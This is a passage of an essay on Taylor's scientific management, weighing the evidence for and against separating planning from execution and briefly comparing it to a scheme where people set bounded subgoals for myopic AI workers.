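# Taylorism's separation of planning from execution, its organizational costs, and which of them reach humans who plan for AI workers

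## What scientific management separated

Scientific management, or Taylorism, is a system for running workshops that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor developed in Pennsylvania steelworks from the early 1880s. Managers study the work, choose the best method and plan each task, and workers carry the task out. Planning here means deciding what to do, in what order, by what method and to what standard. Execution means doing the task as planned. Taylor described the system in *Shop Management* (1911), first presented as a paper to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903, and made the general case for it in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911). His fullest description concerns a large machine shop.

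### The shop before Taylor

Machine shops cut rough castings and forgings into finished parts on lathes, planers and similar machines. According to *Between Craft and Class* (Haydu, 1991), a history of American and British machinists, this work relied on the skill and judgment of craftsmen for most of the nineteenth century. They had learned production techniques through long apprenticeships, and their knowledge gave them a good deal of control over the shop.

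Before scientific management, a machinist decided for each new job how fast to run the lathe, how far to advance the tool at each turn (the feed) and how deep to cut. He also chose the shape of his tools' cutting edges and the tightness of the driving belts. Nobody had written the methods down. Men learned by watching whoever worked next to them, and Taylor estimated that each element of a trade had fifty or a hundred variants in daily use.

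On paper, the foreman decided the order of work. But he alone had to lay out jobs for the whole shop while also finding men, disciplining them, setting prices and supervising the timekeeping. Taylor observed that the foreman got through a fraction of this and left the rest to the men and to the gang bosses, his assistants at each group of machines. A machinist who finished a job might shut down his lathe, look for the foreman to ask what came next, and then search the shop for the tool he needed.

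Historians disagree about how much power this gave workers. Monds, in *Workers' Control and the Historians*, questions the labor historians who describe skilled men of the period as "controlling" production. The word does seem too strong if it means control over everything. Machinists had a large say over method and, in practice, pace, but the employer still set the price paid for each piece and could cut it.

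Those cuts led to what Taylor considered the worst evil of the old shops, "soldiering," or deliberately working below one's capacity. Taylor attributed some of it to ordinary laziness, but he called most of it systematic, meaning that men worked slowly to keep the employer from finding out how fast the work could go.

At the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia, machinists turned a standard forging for 50 cents apiece and finished four or five a day, so they earned $2.00 to $2.50. A machinist who turned ten would have made $5.00. But Taylor wrote that employers generally had a figure in mind for what a man of each class ought to earn in a day, and sooner or later found a way to hold him to it. If that figure was $2.50, the price would fall to 25 cents, and the machinist and everyone who came after him would be doing twice the work for the same money. After two or three such cuts, a man was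 likely to limit his output to prevent another.

When Taylor became a gang boss at Midvale, his workmates had already limited the output of every machine to what he estimated was about a third of a good day's work. They threatened to throw him over the fence if he tried to raise it. He fought them for about three years by dismissing men, cutting piecework pay and training replacements. When friends among them asked his advice, he admitted that in their place he would resist too. This is Taylor's own account, and he had a remedy to promote, but it does not flatter management. Taylor judged that the combined knowledge and skill of the men under him was ten times his own, and he concluded that the main obstacle to cooperation was managers' ignorance of how long a job should take.

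### One job through Taylor's shop

Suppose an order comes in for a machine that needs a steel shaft, turned on a lathe from a rough forging. The steps below are the full system as Taylor prescribed it, though he usually introduced it in stages.

The work begins with time study, well before the order. An observer with a stopwatch breaks a job into elements, such as lifting a piece or setting it in the machine, and times each one, ideally on several skilled workers. He removes the slow and useless movements, combines the quickest ones, and allows for rest and unavoidable delay. Many jobs share elements, so a planner can add up the element times for a job without timing the whole job. Taylor thought time study was the most important part of the system. He generally preferred to time men openly but made exceptions where telling them would cause a row, and a colleague built a notebook with stopwatches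 hidden in the cover for such cases.

Taylor and his colleagues experimented for about 26 years on how twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool, affect the right speed and feed for cutting metal. They put the results on slide rules that gave an answer in under half a minute.

When the order arrives, it goes to the planning department, an office as near as possible to the center of the shop. Clerks there list the parts, drawings and materials. Before the forging reaches the shop floor, a route clerk lays out its path from machine to machine. Daily lists then set which job each machine takes next. This all happens at least a day ahead.

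Several specialists then prepare the instruction card for the lathe work. One works out speeds and tools, another the best motions for setting up and removing the piece, and a third the times. The card lists the drawing and the tools, where to start each cut, how many cuts to take and how deep, the speed and feed for each, the time allowed for each operation, and the pay for finishing within that time. A tool room issues cutters already ground to the standard shape, along with templates and jigs (devices that hold a part or guide a tool).

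Eight "functional" bosses, each with a single kind of duty, replace the machinist's one foreman. Four belong to the planning room: the route clerk, the instruction card clerk, the time and cost clerk, and a disciplinarian who deals with lateness, disobedience and quarrels. The other four work on the shop floor. The gang boss has the next forging and everything it needs waiting at the lathe before the machinist finishes the previous piece, and shows him how to set it up. The speed boss then makes sure the cutting follows the instruction card, if necessary by demonstrating the job himself. The inspector is responsible for quality, and the repair boss for the care of the machine.

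Taylor's colleague H. L. Gantt devised "task work with a bonus", which paid a man his ordinary day's wage whatever happened and a bonus if he finished the task in the time allowed. Taylor's differential piece rate was harsher. For the Midvale forging, it paid 35 cents apiece to a man who turned ten in a day and 25 cents apiece to a man who turned fewer. Ten forgings earned $3.50 and nine earned $2.25, so the tenth was worth $1.25. Taylor insisted that the higher earnings be permanent, because men who expected another cut would go back to soldiering.

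After finishing the shaft, the machinist fills in a card with his time and the other details the planners need to lay out the next day's work. The clerks don't enter his pay until he has filled in the card correctly.

### Which decisions moved

"All possible brain work should be removed from the shop", Taylor wrote. For the machinist, the change came to this:

| Decision | Before | In Taylor's system |
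|---|---|---|
| Which job comes next | Foreman on paper, often the gang boss or the machinist | Planning department |
| Shape and quality of tools | Machinist | Planning department, through the tool room |
| Speed, feed and depth of cut | Machinist | Planning department, with the speed boss enforcing the card |
| Hand motions and setting up | Machinist | Planning department, with the gang boss teaching them |
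| Time a job should take | A tug-of-war between the men and the employer | Planning department, from time study |
| What to do when the card cannot be followed | Largely the machinist | Whichever boss is responsible for that difficulty |
| Whether to adopt a better method | Machinist, for his own work | Management, after a test |

The machinist still did the handwork, reported on his time card, and had the right to make suggestions. Taylor wanted managers to encourage suggestions, test them against the existing standard, and pay a cash premium for any that proved markedly better. The new method would then become the standard for the whole establishment, but everyone had to use the old one until then.

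Shop-floor bosses lost their planning work too, so planning and execution did not divide neatly between management and labor. A gang boss had to follow an instruction from the planning room even when he was convinced he knew a much better way, and try to get it changed afterward through the proper channel. Strict separation is this kind of arrangement, in which those who execute the plan may neither make nor change it.

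Separating planning from execution also changed who could do the job. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, where Taylor installed a planning room, about 95 percent of the men working for a bonus on the roughing machines were former laborers with some training.

Taylor assigned all of the planning to management, yet in the same passage he described an "almost equal division" of work and responsibility between managers and men. That description is misleading about planning, though it may be fair about effort, since managers took on a great deal that they had never done before.

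### Dividing labor, standardizing methods, separating planning

Accounts of Taylorism tend to lump several changes together. A summary from Claremont Graduate University (2026), for example, covers repetitive task components, the "one best way" and managers' responsibility for planning in a couple of sentences. Taylor's shop combined these changes, but a workplace can adopt one without the others, and a cost that comes from one need not come from the rest. Tedium, for instance, might depend more on how small a task is than on who planned it.

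Dividing labor, or splitting a job into small tasks for different people, is much older than Taylor, and so is the loss of skill that people often blame on him. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, analyzed an 1899 US Department of Labor study of hand and machine production and found that the adoption of inanimate power had itself brought deskilling. This deskilling did not require a planning department. Taylor describes a machinist who had spent ten or twelve years making the same few parts in a shop that had already subdivided its work heavily. When Taylor's men came to time him, he was still relying on his own experience to choose speeds and feeds.

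Standardizing a method means having everyone do a given task in the same way. This does not require a separate planner, since a group of machinists could agree on one tool shape and keep to it. Taylor unintentionally illustrated the difference between standardizing work and separating planning from execution when he likened his workman to a surgeon, whom experienced men drill in the best known methods and instruments. The comparison is a good defense of standard methods, but a surgeon who has finished training goes on to plan operations.

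Separating planning from execution means giving them to different people. The management writer Peter Drucker agreed that the two are distinct kinds of work but denied that different people must therefore do them. Separation depends on standardization, because a planner in an office cannot specify how long a cut should take if every lathe has a different tool in it. But a shop can standardize its tools and still let workers plan their own work.

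AI has revived the question of who should plan. In one proposed arrangement, a person breaks a long project into subgoals, which are short, bounded tasks, and AI systems, here called AI workers, complete them one at a time. If the project is to move a company's records to a new database, a subgoal might be to write and test the code that converts a single table. The AI worker returns the result without planning beyond that step, and the person decides what comes next. Some versions call for a myopic agent, an AI system trained to optimize only over a short horizon so that it has no incentive to pursue longer plans of its own. That lack of incentive is much of the arrangement's appeal to people concerned with safety. The arrangement only partly resembles Taylor's shop. His planners specified the depth of every cut, whereas a person who sets a subgoal may let the AI worker choose its method.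 However, the AI worker has no say in which step follows or whether the sequence still makes sense.

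## The case for separating planning from execution

Taylor's case for the planning department starts from his belief that every trade had a best method that nobody in the trade knew, because nobody there had done the kind of study needed to find it. He advised timing ten or fifteen men who were especially good at a job, preferably in different establishments and different parts of the country.

A man running a lathe can't do this kind of study. He is busy all day and sees only the people near him, and timing his work takes a second person. Taylor pointed out that even a machinist with a gift for such study could not work at his machine and at a desk at the same time. He would also have a reason to keep a discovery to himself, since it would let him produce and earn more than his workmates. A company could afford the experiments and teach the result to everyone.

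Using the results takes work too. The records for an ordinary machine shop filled thousands of pages, and Taylor concluded that planning was a specialty that called for a different type of man. He went further and claimed that in almost all the mechanical trades, the man best suited to the work lacked the education or intelligence to understand the science behind it. That claim is insulting, and the case for separate planners doesn't depend on it. If study takes time and records that people on the shop floor don't have, a separate planner may help even when the worker is cleverer.

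A planner can also see many jobs at once. About 600 shovelers and other laborers worked in Bethlehem Steel's yard, which was roughly two miles long. The shovelers brought their own shovels, and a man might use the same one to lift 30 pounds of iron ore and then less than 4 pounds of coal. Taylor's experiments indicated that a good shoveler moved the most in a day at about 21 pounds a load, so the company stocked eight to ten kinds of shovels and similar tools. Clerks with maps of the yard sent each man where the work was. A shoveler might have worked out for himself that his shovel was too small for coal, but he could hardly have known that a gang at the far end of the yard was short of men. By the third year, according to Taylor, about 140 men were doing what had taken 400 to 600. Tonnage per man rose from 16 to 59 a day and average daily earnings from $1.15 to $1.88, while the cost of handling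 a ton fell from 7.2 cents to 3.3 cents, including the planners' wages.

### Babbage and the price of skill

The English mathematician Charles Babbage had made an economic argument for this kind of arrangement decades earlier, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He observed that an employer who splits a job into parts can buy exactly the amount of skill each part needs. In the pin-making he analyzed, wages ran from 4½ pence a day for a boy to 6 shillings for the man who whitened the pins. If that man made the whole pin, the employer would pay 6 shillings a day for work that was mostly worth far less. Babbage calculated that the pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much to make, even if the man worked as fast as the specialists.

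Babbage applied the same reasoning to mental work. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple numerical steps, and sixty to eighty people did the additions and subtractions. Most of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more.

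Choosing the speed for a cut in a machine shop requires expertise, but only for a few minutes per job. If every machinist makes that choice, the employer must pay for the expertise all day at every lathe. With a planning room, he needs only a few experts, which is how Bethlehem could run its roughing machines with former laborers. This saves the employer money, though some of the saving may come at the expense of machinists whose skill used to command a higher wage.

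### Pig iron at Bethlehem

Taylor's most famous case involved nearly the simplest work he could find. In 1899 Bethlehem had some 80,000 tons of pig iron to load onto railroad cars. A gang of about 75 men carried the 92-pound bars, or "pigs", up a plank. Each man loaded an average of 12.5 long tons (of 2,240 pounds) a day, for $1.15. American Heritage's *vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man* puts that daily load at 304 pigs.

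Taylor decided that a first-class man should load 47 to 48 tons of pig iron a day. He picked a laborer he called Schmidt and offered him $1.85 a day to do exactly as he was told, with "no back talk". A man with a watch stood over Schmidt and told him when to lift, walk and sit down. Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on the first day and, in Taylor's telling, hardly ever missed that figure over the next three years. His output nearly quadrupled for about 60 percent more pay, which cut the labor cost per ton from 9.2 cents to 3.9.

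The planner supposedly knew how a worker should rest. Taylor's colleague Carl Barth had studied years of data on heavy labor and calculated that a strong man carrying 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for only 43 percent of the day, or 58 percent with 46-pound half-pigs. Standing still with a pig tired a man about as much as walking with it. Left to himself, Schmidt would have chased the higher wage without resting and worn himself out by noon.

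Much of this story seems to be invented, though if true it would be an excellent example of a planner who knows something that a willing worker doesn't. Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni, in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), compared it with a report that two Bethlehem managers, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, had written in June 1899. The managers had watched picked men load at top speed, projected that pace to about 75 tons for a ten-hour day, and taken off 40 percent for rest and delays, which left 45 tons. The 40 percent looks much more like a guess than a law of fatigue. The first men the managers chose refused to work at the new piece rate. Schmidt was a real laborer named Henry Noll, but Wrege and Perroni concluded that Taylor's tale about him was mainly fiction. Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, likewise called it "largely apocryphal".

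Some of the embellishment may have come from Morris Cooke, an associate who helped Taylor write the book. According to *Letter to the Editor*, a published letter on how Cooke put the material together, Cooke took the pig-iron and shoveling stories from Taylor's talks and elaborated on them like a reporter livening up a dull story. The shoveling figures therefore call for some caution too.

Taylor knew that people doubted the 47.5 tons, and he defended the figure with arithmetic in a footnote. There he used 42 percent as the share of a 600-minute day that a man spent under load, which gives 252 minutes, or about 13 seconds per pig. At Taylor's stated walking pace, a man covers the average carry of 36 feet in 13 seconds. The figures are consistent, but they leave no time for picking up the pig, and Taylor needed his men to run up the plank. Their consistency also doesn't show that anyone measured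 them.

Even from Taylor's own account, it is hard to tell how much the planning achieved. Only about one man in eight in the gang could keep up the new pace, so he was comparing the average of a whole gang with its strongest members, who were also earning 60 percent more. The effect of planning is similarly unclear at a factory that made bicycle bearing balls, where 35 women came to do the inspecting that had taken 120. Taylor gave most of the credit to choosing women with quick perception.

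### Cutting metal

The metal-cutting research is much better evidence. Taylor and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, spent $150,000 to $200,000, and cut more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips. They changed one variable at a time and tried to hold the other eleven constant, which Taylor found hardest. A machinist could cut very soft steel 100 times as fast as the hardest metal they tried. A heavy stream of water on the tool allowed 41 percent more speed, while changing the angle of the tool's lip from 68 to 61 degrees made a difference of about 2 percent.

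One of the resulting formulas was V = 90/T^(1/8), where V is the cutting speed and T is how long the tool lasts before it needs regrinding. Because the exponent is small, a slight increase in speed greatly shortens the tool's life. A tool that lasts 90 minutes at one speed lasts only 20 minutes when run about 20 percent faster. A machinist would know from experience that fast cutting wears out tools, but he would have trouble judging the size of the effect by eye while also considering the other variables. Solving the equations by hand took a good mathematician two to six hours, often longer than the job itself, so Taylor's group spent years developing slide rules.

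Taylor tested this knowledge against the machinist who had made the same few parts for ten or twelve years. The shop's superintendent thought Taylor's promise to double its output was an empty boast, and he chose the machine for the trial himself. Both sides watched as observers recorded the old times. Taylor's men then analyzed the lathe with slide rules, changed its pulleys, reshaped the tools, and produced the same kinds of parts two and a half to nine times as fast. The shop already used high-speed steel, an alloy Taylor had helped develop for cutting tools, so the tool material doesn't explain the gain. Within three years, by Taylor's account, the whole shop had more than doubled its output per man, and daily earnings had risen by about 35 percent.

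Taylor himself reported the trial, but a skeptic picked the machine, and engineers elsewhere could test the metal-cutting methods themselves. Nelson describes widespread experiments by German engineering firms after a long report on Taylor's work appeared in Germany in 1901.

But the machinist also lacked authority. Taylor found that manufacturers had set fewer than one machine in a hundred anywhere near the right speed. A machinist who guessed the right speed would still have needed new pulleys, which he couldn't order. The slide rules also complicate the case for a planning room. Taylor wrote that any good mechanic could work one, and that machinists with no mathematics had been using them daily for years. Specialists clearly had to do the research, but once they had put the answer on a slide rule, the machinist could presumably look up his own speeds. Taylor would have replied that the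 machinist still needed help with the hand work, and that somebody had to coordinate the shop.

### Laying bricks

Frank Gilbreth, a building contractor who had studied bricklaying in his youth, analyzed each motion in the trade. Bricklayers bent to the level of their feet for each brick, turned it over to find its best face, and tapped it into place with a trowel. Gilbreth designed an adjustable scaffold that held the bricks and mortar at a convenient height. He had a laborer sort the bricks beforehand and set them on a frame with the best edge up. He had the mortar mixed so that a bricklayer could press each brick into place by hand, and he taught his men to pick up a brick with one hand while filling the trowel with the other.

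Gilbreth cut the motions per brick from eighteen to five, and in one case to two. On a factory wall twelve inches thick, his selected and trained bricklayers averaged 350 bricks an hour each, compared with 120 under the usual methods in that part of the country. These are Gilbreth's own figures, as reported by Taylor, and they leave out the laborers who sorted the bricks and raised the scaffold. Those laborers were cheap, as in Babbage's argument, but their wages still added to the cost of the work.

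Taylor thought it "highly likely" that individual bricklayers had noticed the useless motions Gilbreth identified many times over the centuries. They couldn't act on it, because bricklayers work in a row and the walls have to rise together, so nobody can go much faster than the man beside him. A bricklayer also couldn't order a new scaffold or tell the mortar mixers what to do. Taylor therefore wanted management to enforce the new methods on everyone at once. This seems to me a stronger argument than the one about workers' ignorance, but it supports central authority over the things workers share more than it supports a planner's control over each man's movements.

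If bricklayers had seen the waste, a system that chooses their methods for them needs a way to hear from them. Taylor replied that management would test workers' suggestions, and he argued that this drew out more real initiative than the old system, in which a good idea often stayed with the man who had it. His reply is reasonable for improvements that can wait for a test, but a worker who had to keep to the standard method had little chance to try an idea before proposing it.

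### What employers did with the system

Nelson counted 181 American factories where Taylor's associates introduced scientific management between 1901 and 1915. The consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, schedules, routing and records. In a third of the factories these changes caused so much controversy that the consultants never got to time and motion study, and only a small minority of plants used individual instruction cards. At least half of the employees were essentially onlookers. Nelson concluded that more of the working day went into production because there were fewer delays, and that earnings rose in most cases. This is decent evidence for central scheduling, but much weaker evidence for planning each worker's task in detail, because few employers went that far.

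Some employers used time study simply to cut piece rates. In 1913, managers at the tire maker Firestone gave a stopwatch to an employee with no experience of time study and asked him to find out why the tire workers earned so much. He timed them for a day and decided the rates were too high. The managers cut the rates, and the workers went on strike.

Nelson also attributes the best-known strike against scientific management to fear of such cuts. In August 1911, molders at the Watertown Arsenal, an Army weapons works in Massachusetts, walked out over time study in the foundry. They returned after about a week, but the dispute led to a congressional investigation, at which Taylor testified. Congress later barred stopwatch studies and bonus payments at the arsenals.

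Taylor boasted that in thirty years there had never been a strike among men working under his principles. When strikes occurred, he could say that the employer had adopted the stopwatch without the principles. He told of one company with three to four thousand employees where managers ignored his advice to go slowly, drove the men harder for little extra pay, and brought on a series of strikes. The distinction is partly fair, but the boast cannot be tested if a strike disqualifies a shop from counting as scientific management. The molders at Watertown also could not know in advance how their managers would use the stopwatch times.

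The economist Robert Hoxie studied scientific management in practice for the US Commission on Industrial Relations, with one adviser sympathetic to management and another from the labor movement. His report, *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915), covered about 35 establishments and found none that followed Taylor's system completely. Hoxie also found that time study depended heavily on the judgment of the observer, who had to choose which workers to time and how much to allow for fatigue and delay, as Gillespie and Wolle had done when they took off their 40 percent. Taylor had hoped that science would determine a fair day's work and end the haggling. Hoxie's findings make that hope look unrealistic, though they leave open whether planners can find better methods.

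### Knowledge hierarchies

A modern version of the argument doesn't depend on Taylor's low opinion of workers. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) assumes that learning and asking for help both take effort. Workers in his model run into both common and rare problems as they produce. It makes sense to teach every worker to solve the common ones, because they will all use that knowledge often. Most workers would seldom use knowledge of a rare problem, so it makes sense for a few specialists to learn it and for workers to pass such problems up to them.

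Suppose each worker gets one problem an hour and can solve the most common 80 percent. A specialist can solve 95 percent, and each question takes 15 minutes of her time whether or not she knows the answer. Twenty workers will send her four questions an hour, which takes all her time. Together the 21 people solve 19 problems an hour, or about 0.90 each, compared with 0.80 if they all worked alone and could solve only the most common problems. If everyone learned what the specialist knows, they could solve more, but the firm would have to train 21 people instead of one.

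Now suppose that each question takes her a full hour, perhaps because the problem is hard to describe. She can then help only five workers, and the six of them solve 4.75 problems an hour, or 0.79 each. They would be slightly better off without a specialist. In general, workers should learn less and ask more when communication gets easier, and should learn more and handle more problems themselves when learning gets easier.

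Some evidence suggests that such hierarchies raise output. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard applied a related model to American lawyers and estimated that working in hierarchies raises their output by at least 30 percent. They inferred this gain from lawyers' earnings and the way lawyers organize their work, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, who both helped develop the theory, found in their survey *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical work had confirmed many of its main predictions, though they described that literature as still young.

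Garicano's hierarchy, like Taylor's shop, concentrates knowledge that is hard to acquire in a few people. But Garicano's workers handle common problems themselves and go to a specialist when they get stuck, whereas Taylor's planners settled even the common problems in advance. A junior lawyer can draft most of a contract and ask a partner about one unusual clause. A machinist in Taylor's shop had to follow an instruction card for every cut, including those he already knew how to make. Garicano also assumes that a worker can tell when a problem is beyond him and can explain it to somebody else.

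## The case against separation, from lost knowledge to rigidity and control

Garicano's specialists hold knowledge that would cost too much to teach everyone. But workers also know things that the specialists don't, and some critics of separation argue that an organization wastes this knowledge when it takes decisions away from workers. Others say that separation makes an organization slow to change, or that employers adopted it mainly for power over their workers. One of these criticisms can be right even if another is wrong. For example, an employer might want a planning office for the power it gives him and still get more output from it.

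### What the planner doesn't know

Suppose a machinist in Taylor's shop finds that a forging is much harder at one end than the other. The clerk who wrote the instruction card the day before assumed an ordinary forging, so only the machinist knows that the card is wrong. Local knowledge is what only the person doing the work knows about present conditions, including what he can't easily put into words.

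In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for the importance of local knowledge. He conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought his contemporaries had forgotten the knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place". For example, somebody knows that a machine is not fully used, that a surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies, or that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge can't be derived from general rules, and it soon goes out of date.

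Hayek argued that people need new plans only because things change. If conditions stayed as expected, a planner could settle everything once. Production keeps going because people adjust it every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Sending reports to a central office doesn't solve the problem, because whoever compiles the statistics has to lump together things that differ in location or quality. For example, a report that the shop has forty idle lathe-hours leaves out that the idle lathe chatters on long shafts.

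Hayek was writing about whole economies, and his solution was the price system. A manufacturer who uses tin can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause, because a higher price gives him reason to use less. A machinist has no such price. He knows that his forging is hard, but he may not know that a customer is waiting for a different job. Hayek acknowledged that the "man on the spot" also needs information about the wider system. Inside a firm, therefore, his argument is a much stronger case for letting the machinist adjust the cut than for letting him choose the next job. Taylor could also reply that a speed boss was there to deal with hard forgings, though the machinist might have to wait for him.

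A planner who lacks local knowledge may not be able to get it by asking. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," and the knowledge we can't tell is now known as tacit knowledge. His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the fall, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the curve has to vary inversely with the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi also described an imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary that failed for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

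Machinists also have this sort of knowledge. Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011), a history of automation first published in 1984, reports that General Electric engineers who recorded machinists' movements in the late 1940s noticed that the machinists compensated for tool wear without realizing they were doing so. A planner who interviewed these machinists would not have learned about the adjustments.

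Still, other methods may capture knowledge that a worker can't describe. The General Electric engineers recorded the adjustments on tape without anyone describing them, and Taylor's experiments found relationships between speed and tool life that no machinist could have told him. Such methods are limited because conditions vary. A recording of how a man compensated for yesterday's worn tool is of little use if today's tool is wearing faster.

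In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott extended the argument to practical know-how in general, which he called *metis*. Even a captain who is an expert navigator on the open sea hands over to a local pilot to enter a harbor, because the pilot knows its currents and sandbars. Scott also described a factory in centrally planned East Germany that depended on two employees whose real work appeared in no plan. One was brilliant at improvising repairs to old machinery. The other stocked up on goods such as soap powder and wine, which he bartered for parts when the factory ran short.

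### Working to rule

Workers can demonstrate how much a plan leaves out by following it exactly. In a work-to-rule, they stay on the job but do only what the official rules require, which can badly slow the work or stop it. Scott gives the example of Paris taxi drivers, who have brought traffic to a halt by obeying every provision of the traffic code. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, the maker of earthmoving equipment, workers returned to the procedures the engineers had specified and dropped the quicker ones they had worked out themselves.

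If output falls when workers follow the written plan exactly, the plan is incomplete, and they must normally do something it leaves out. They may skip a pointless step, fetch a missing part or correct a mistake in a drawing. They usually don't mention it, so the planners may believe that the plan is working.

*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes a case of this at a Connecticut plant, where operators ran machine tools from punched tapes that other people had programmed. The operators had no official part in programming, but they often read the tape as it ran, partly to catch programming errors before these spoiled a piece.

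A work-to-rule is a bargaining tactic, however, so its results exaggerate how badly plans work when followed exactly. Workers who want to hurt their employer will choose the most damaging reading of a rule. Managers also write some rules to protect themselves from blame if there is an accident, and don't expect anyone to follow them on an ordinary day. The tactic does show that workers in these workplaces constantly had to correct the plans they carried out, but it doesn't follow that they should have written those plans. An employer might do better to keep the planning office and let workers depart from the plan when it is plainly wrong, though that would no longer be strict separation.

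### Firms that could not change

In *The Management of Innovation* (1961), the sociologist Tom Burns and the psychologist G. M. Stalker compared about twenty British firms, many of them in electronics. In firms they called mechanistic, each person has a precisely defined task, instructions come from above, and only the people at the top are supposed to see how the tasks fit together. In organic firms, people redefine their jobs as problems come up, talk to whoever knows the answer regardless of rank, and exchange advice more than orders.

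A rayon mill that ran the same process day after day did well with mechanistic management. But established Scottish firms ran into trouble when they tried to move into electronics after the Second World War. In about half of these cases, the new laboratory team broke up or its leader resigned.

Burns and Stalker explained why a mechanistic firm struggles when its market and technology are both changing. A manager in such a firm is supposed to pass unfamiliar problems up the hierarchy. Few arise in stable conditions, but when the market and technology are changing, nearly everyone has them, and a line forms outside the chief executive's door. Garicano's specialist runs out of time in the same way when each question takes her too long. Some firms responded by creating new specialists and departments, which made matters worse because the new people's jobs depended on the difficulties continuing.

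The best reply to this criticism is in Burns and Stalker's own book. They denied that one style was better everywhere and considered the mechanistic style well suited to stable conditions. They also found that under organic management, managers who could not say where their jobs began and ended felt insecure. Their evidence comes from interviews and observation at a small number of firms and mostly concerns managers and engineers. It is therefore more useful for understanding poor communication between a laboratory and a sales office than for understanding how a machinist works from an instruction card.

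Ford's Model T is the most famous factory case. The touring car cost $850 when it was introduced in 1908 and $290 by the mid-1920s. Abernathy and Wayne (1974), in *Limits of the learning curve*, calculated that the car's inflation-adjusted price fell by about 15 percent each time Ford doubled its total output of the model. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by four-fifths. Ford achieved this by making only one model and filling its plants with machines that could make nothing else. Each investment in these machines made the Model T cheaper to build but also made it more expensive to switch to a new model.

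Then buyers turned to closed cars, which went from 43 percent of the American market in 1924 to 85 percent in 1927. Ford had designed the Model T as a light, open car. According to Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence*, the chassis alone grew from 900 pounds in 1909 to 1,272 pounds by 1927, mostly because of heavier steels, and a 1917 change to suit poorer gasoline cut the engine to 20 horsepower. Ford stopped making the car in May 1927 and did not unveil its successor, the Model A, until December. Abernathy and Wayne put the loss at $200 million. The company replaced about 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt 25,000 more and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit.

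It is less clear what this had to do with separating planning from execution. Womack (2016), a leading advocate of the lean methods that Toyota pioneered, sees a connection. He writes in *Jim Womack takes on the legacy of Taylor and Ford* that Ford's managers and workers consulted intensively about each task until the company completed its Highland Park complex in 1914. As the company grew, managers increasingly just told workers what to do, on the advice of industrial engineers. Managers presumably then heard fewer ideas from the shop floor. But giving workers a say in planning would not have made a machine built to bore four-cylinder blocks able to bore six-cylinder ones.

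Chevrolet's factories switched from a four-cylinder to a six-cylinder engine in late 1928 with a shutdown of about three weeks, according to the historian David Hounshell's *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984). Their machines were more general-purpose than Ford's, and workers could refit them for a new part. Chevrolet's production workers did not plan their own work either, so Ford's trouble seems to have come mainly from its machinery and from Henry Ford's reluctance to give up the Model T. Ford had still sold 15 million cars under its rigid system before that system failed.

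Womack complains more directly that Taylor left improvement to experts who did not consult the workers. That is unfair to Taylor's written system, in which managers tested workers' suggestions and paid for the good ones, but it may be fair to many of the workplaces that followed. A worker has little reason to reveal a better method if his last one became compulsory for everyone and he got no reward for it.

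### Who gains control

Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became a socialist writer and publisher, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that separation served to transfer control over work from workers to managers. An employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. If only the worker knows how to do the job, he also has a large say in how much gets done. Managers therefore collect the workers' knowledge, keep it in the planning department, and use it to dictate each step. Eventually the workers no longer understand the process well enough to argue.

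Braverman could quote Taylor in support. Taylor wrote that his system would not reach its full possibilities until men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because such men were cheaper. He also argued that a workman has neither the time nor the money to study his own job. Braverman agreed that this was true under capitalism, where only owners can afford such a study. He concluded that workers were losing control of their labor, as they had already lost control of their tools.

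Taylor had answered similar complaints in his own day. He said that people who sympathized with the machinist overlooked the laborer, who moved up to better-paid machine work, and that machinists could rise too, because the new system needed more bosses. The experience of Bethlehem's former laborers supports his first point. Braverman answered that promotions in a growing industry hide a long decline in the skill that most jobs require. He presents this as a conflict between employers and workers, but Nelson writes that the engineers who preceded Taylor also sought to move power from foremen to plant managers. Nelson also notes, which fits Braverman's account better, that many machine-shop owners brought in time study and incentive pay partly to draw their men away from the unions.

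The sociologist Michael Burawoy doubted that managers ever gained the kind of control Braverman described. In the mid-1970s he worked as a machine operator at an Allis-Chalmers engine plant, where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked thirty years earlier. Burawoy (2012) recalls in *Manufacturing Consent revisited* that the operators treated their production quotas as a game they called "making out". They used tricks and favors to produce enough to earn a bonus, but avoided reporting more than 140 percent of the standard for fear of a rate cut. Managers mostly tolerated this because men absorbed in the game worked hard without much supervision.

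If Burawoy is right, allowing workers a moderate amount of freedom on the shop floor may serve the employer better than taking every decision away from them. This is a strong objection to the idea that separation delivers complete control, but it leaves open whether employers wanted complete control and failed to get it.

### The machine that copied a machinist

David Noble's history of automatic machine tools offers a better test of motives, because engineers had two ways to automate the same work. In the first, which General Electric called record-playback, a machinist made one part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them to make more. In the second, numerical control, a programmer described the part mathematically from a drawing, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and coded it on tape as hundreds or thousands of instructions.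 Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for every new part, while numerical control let office staff do the planning.

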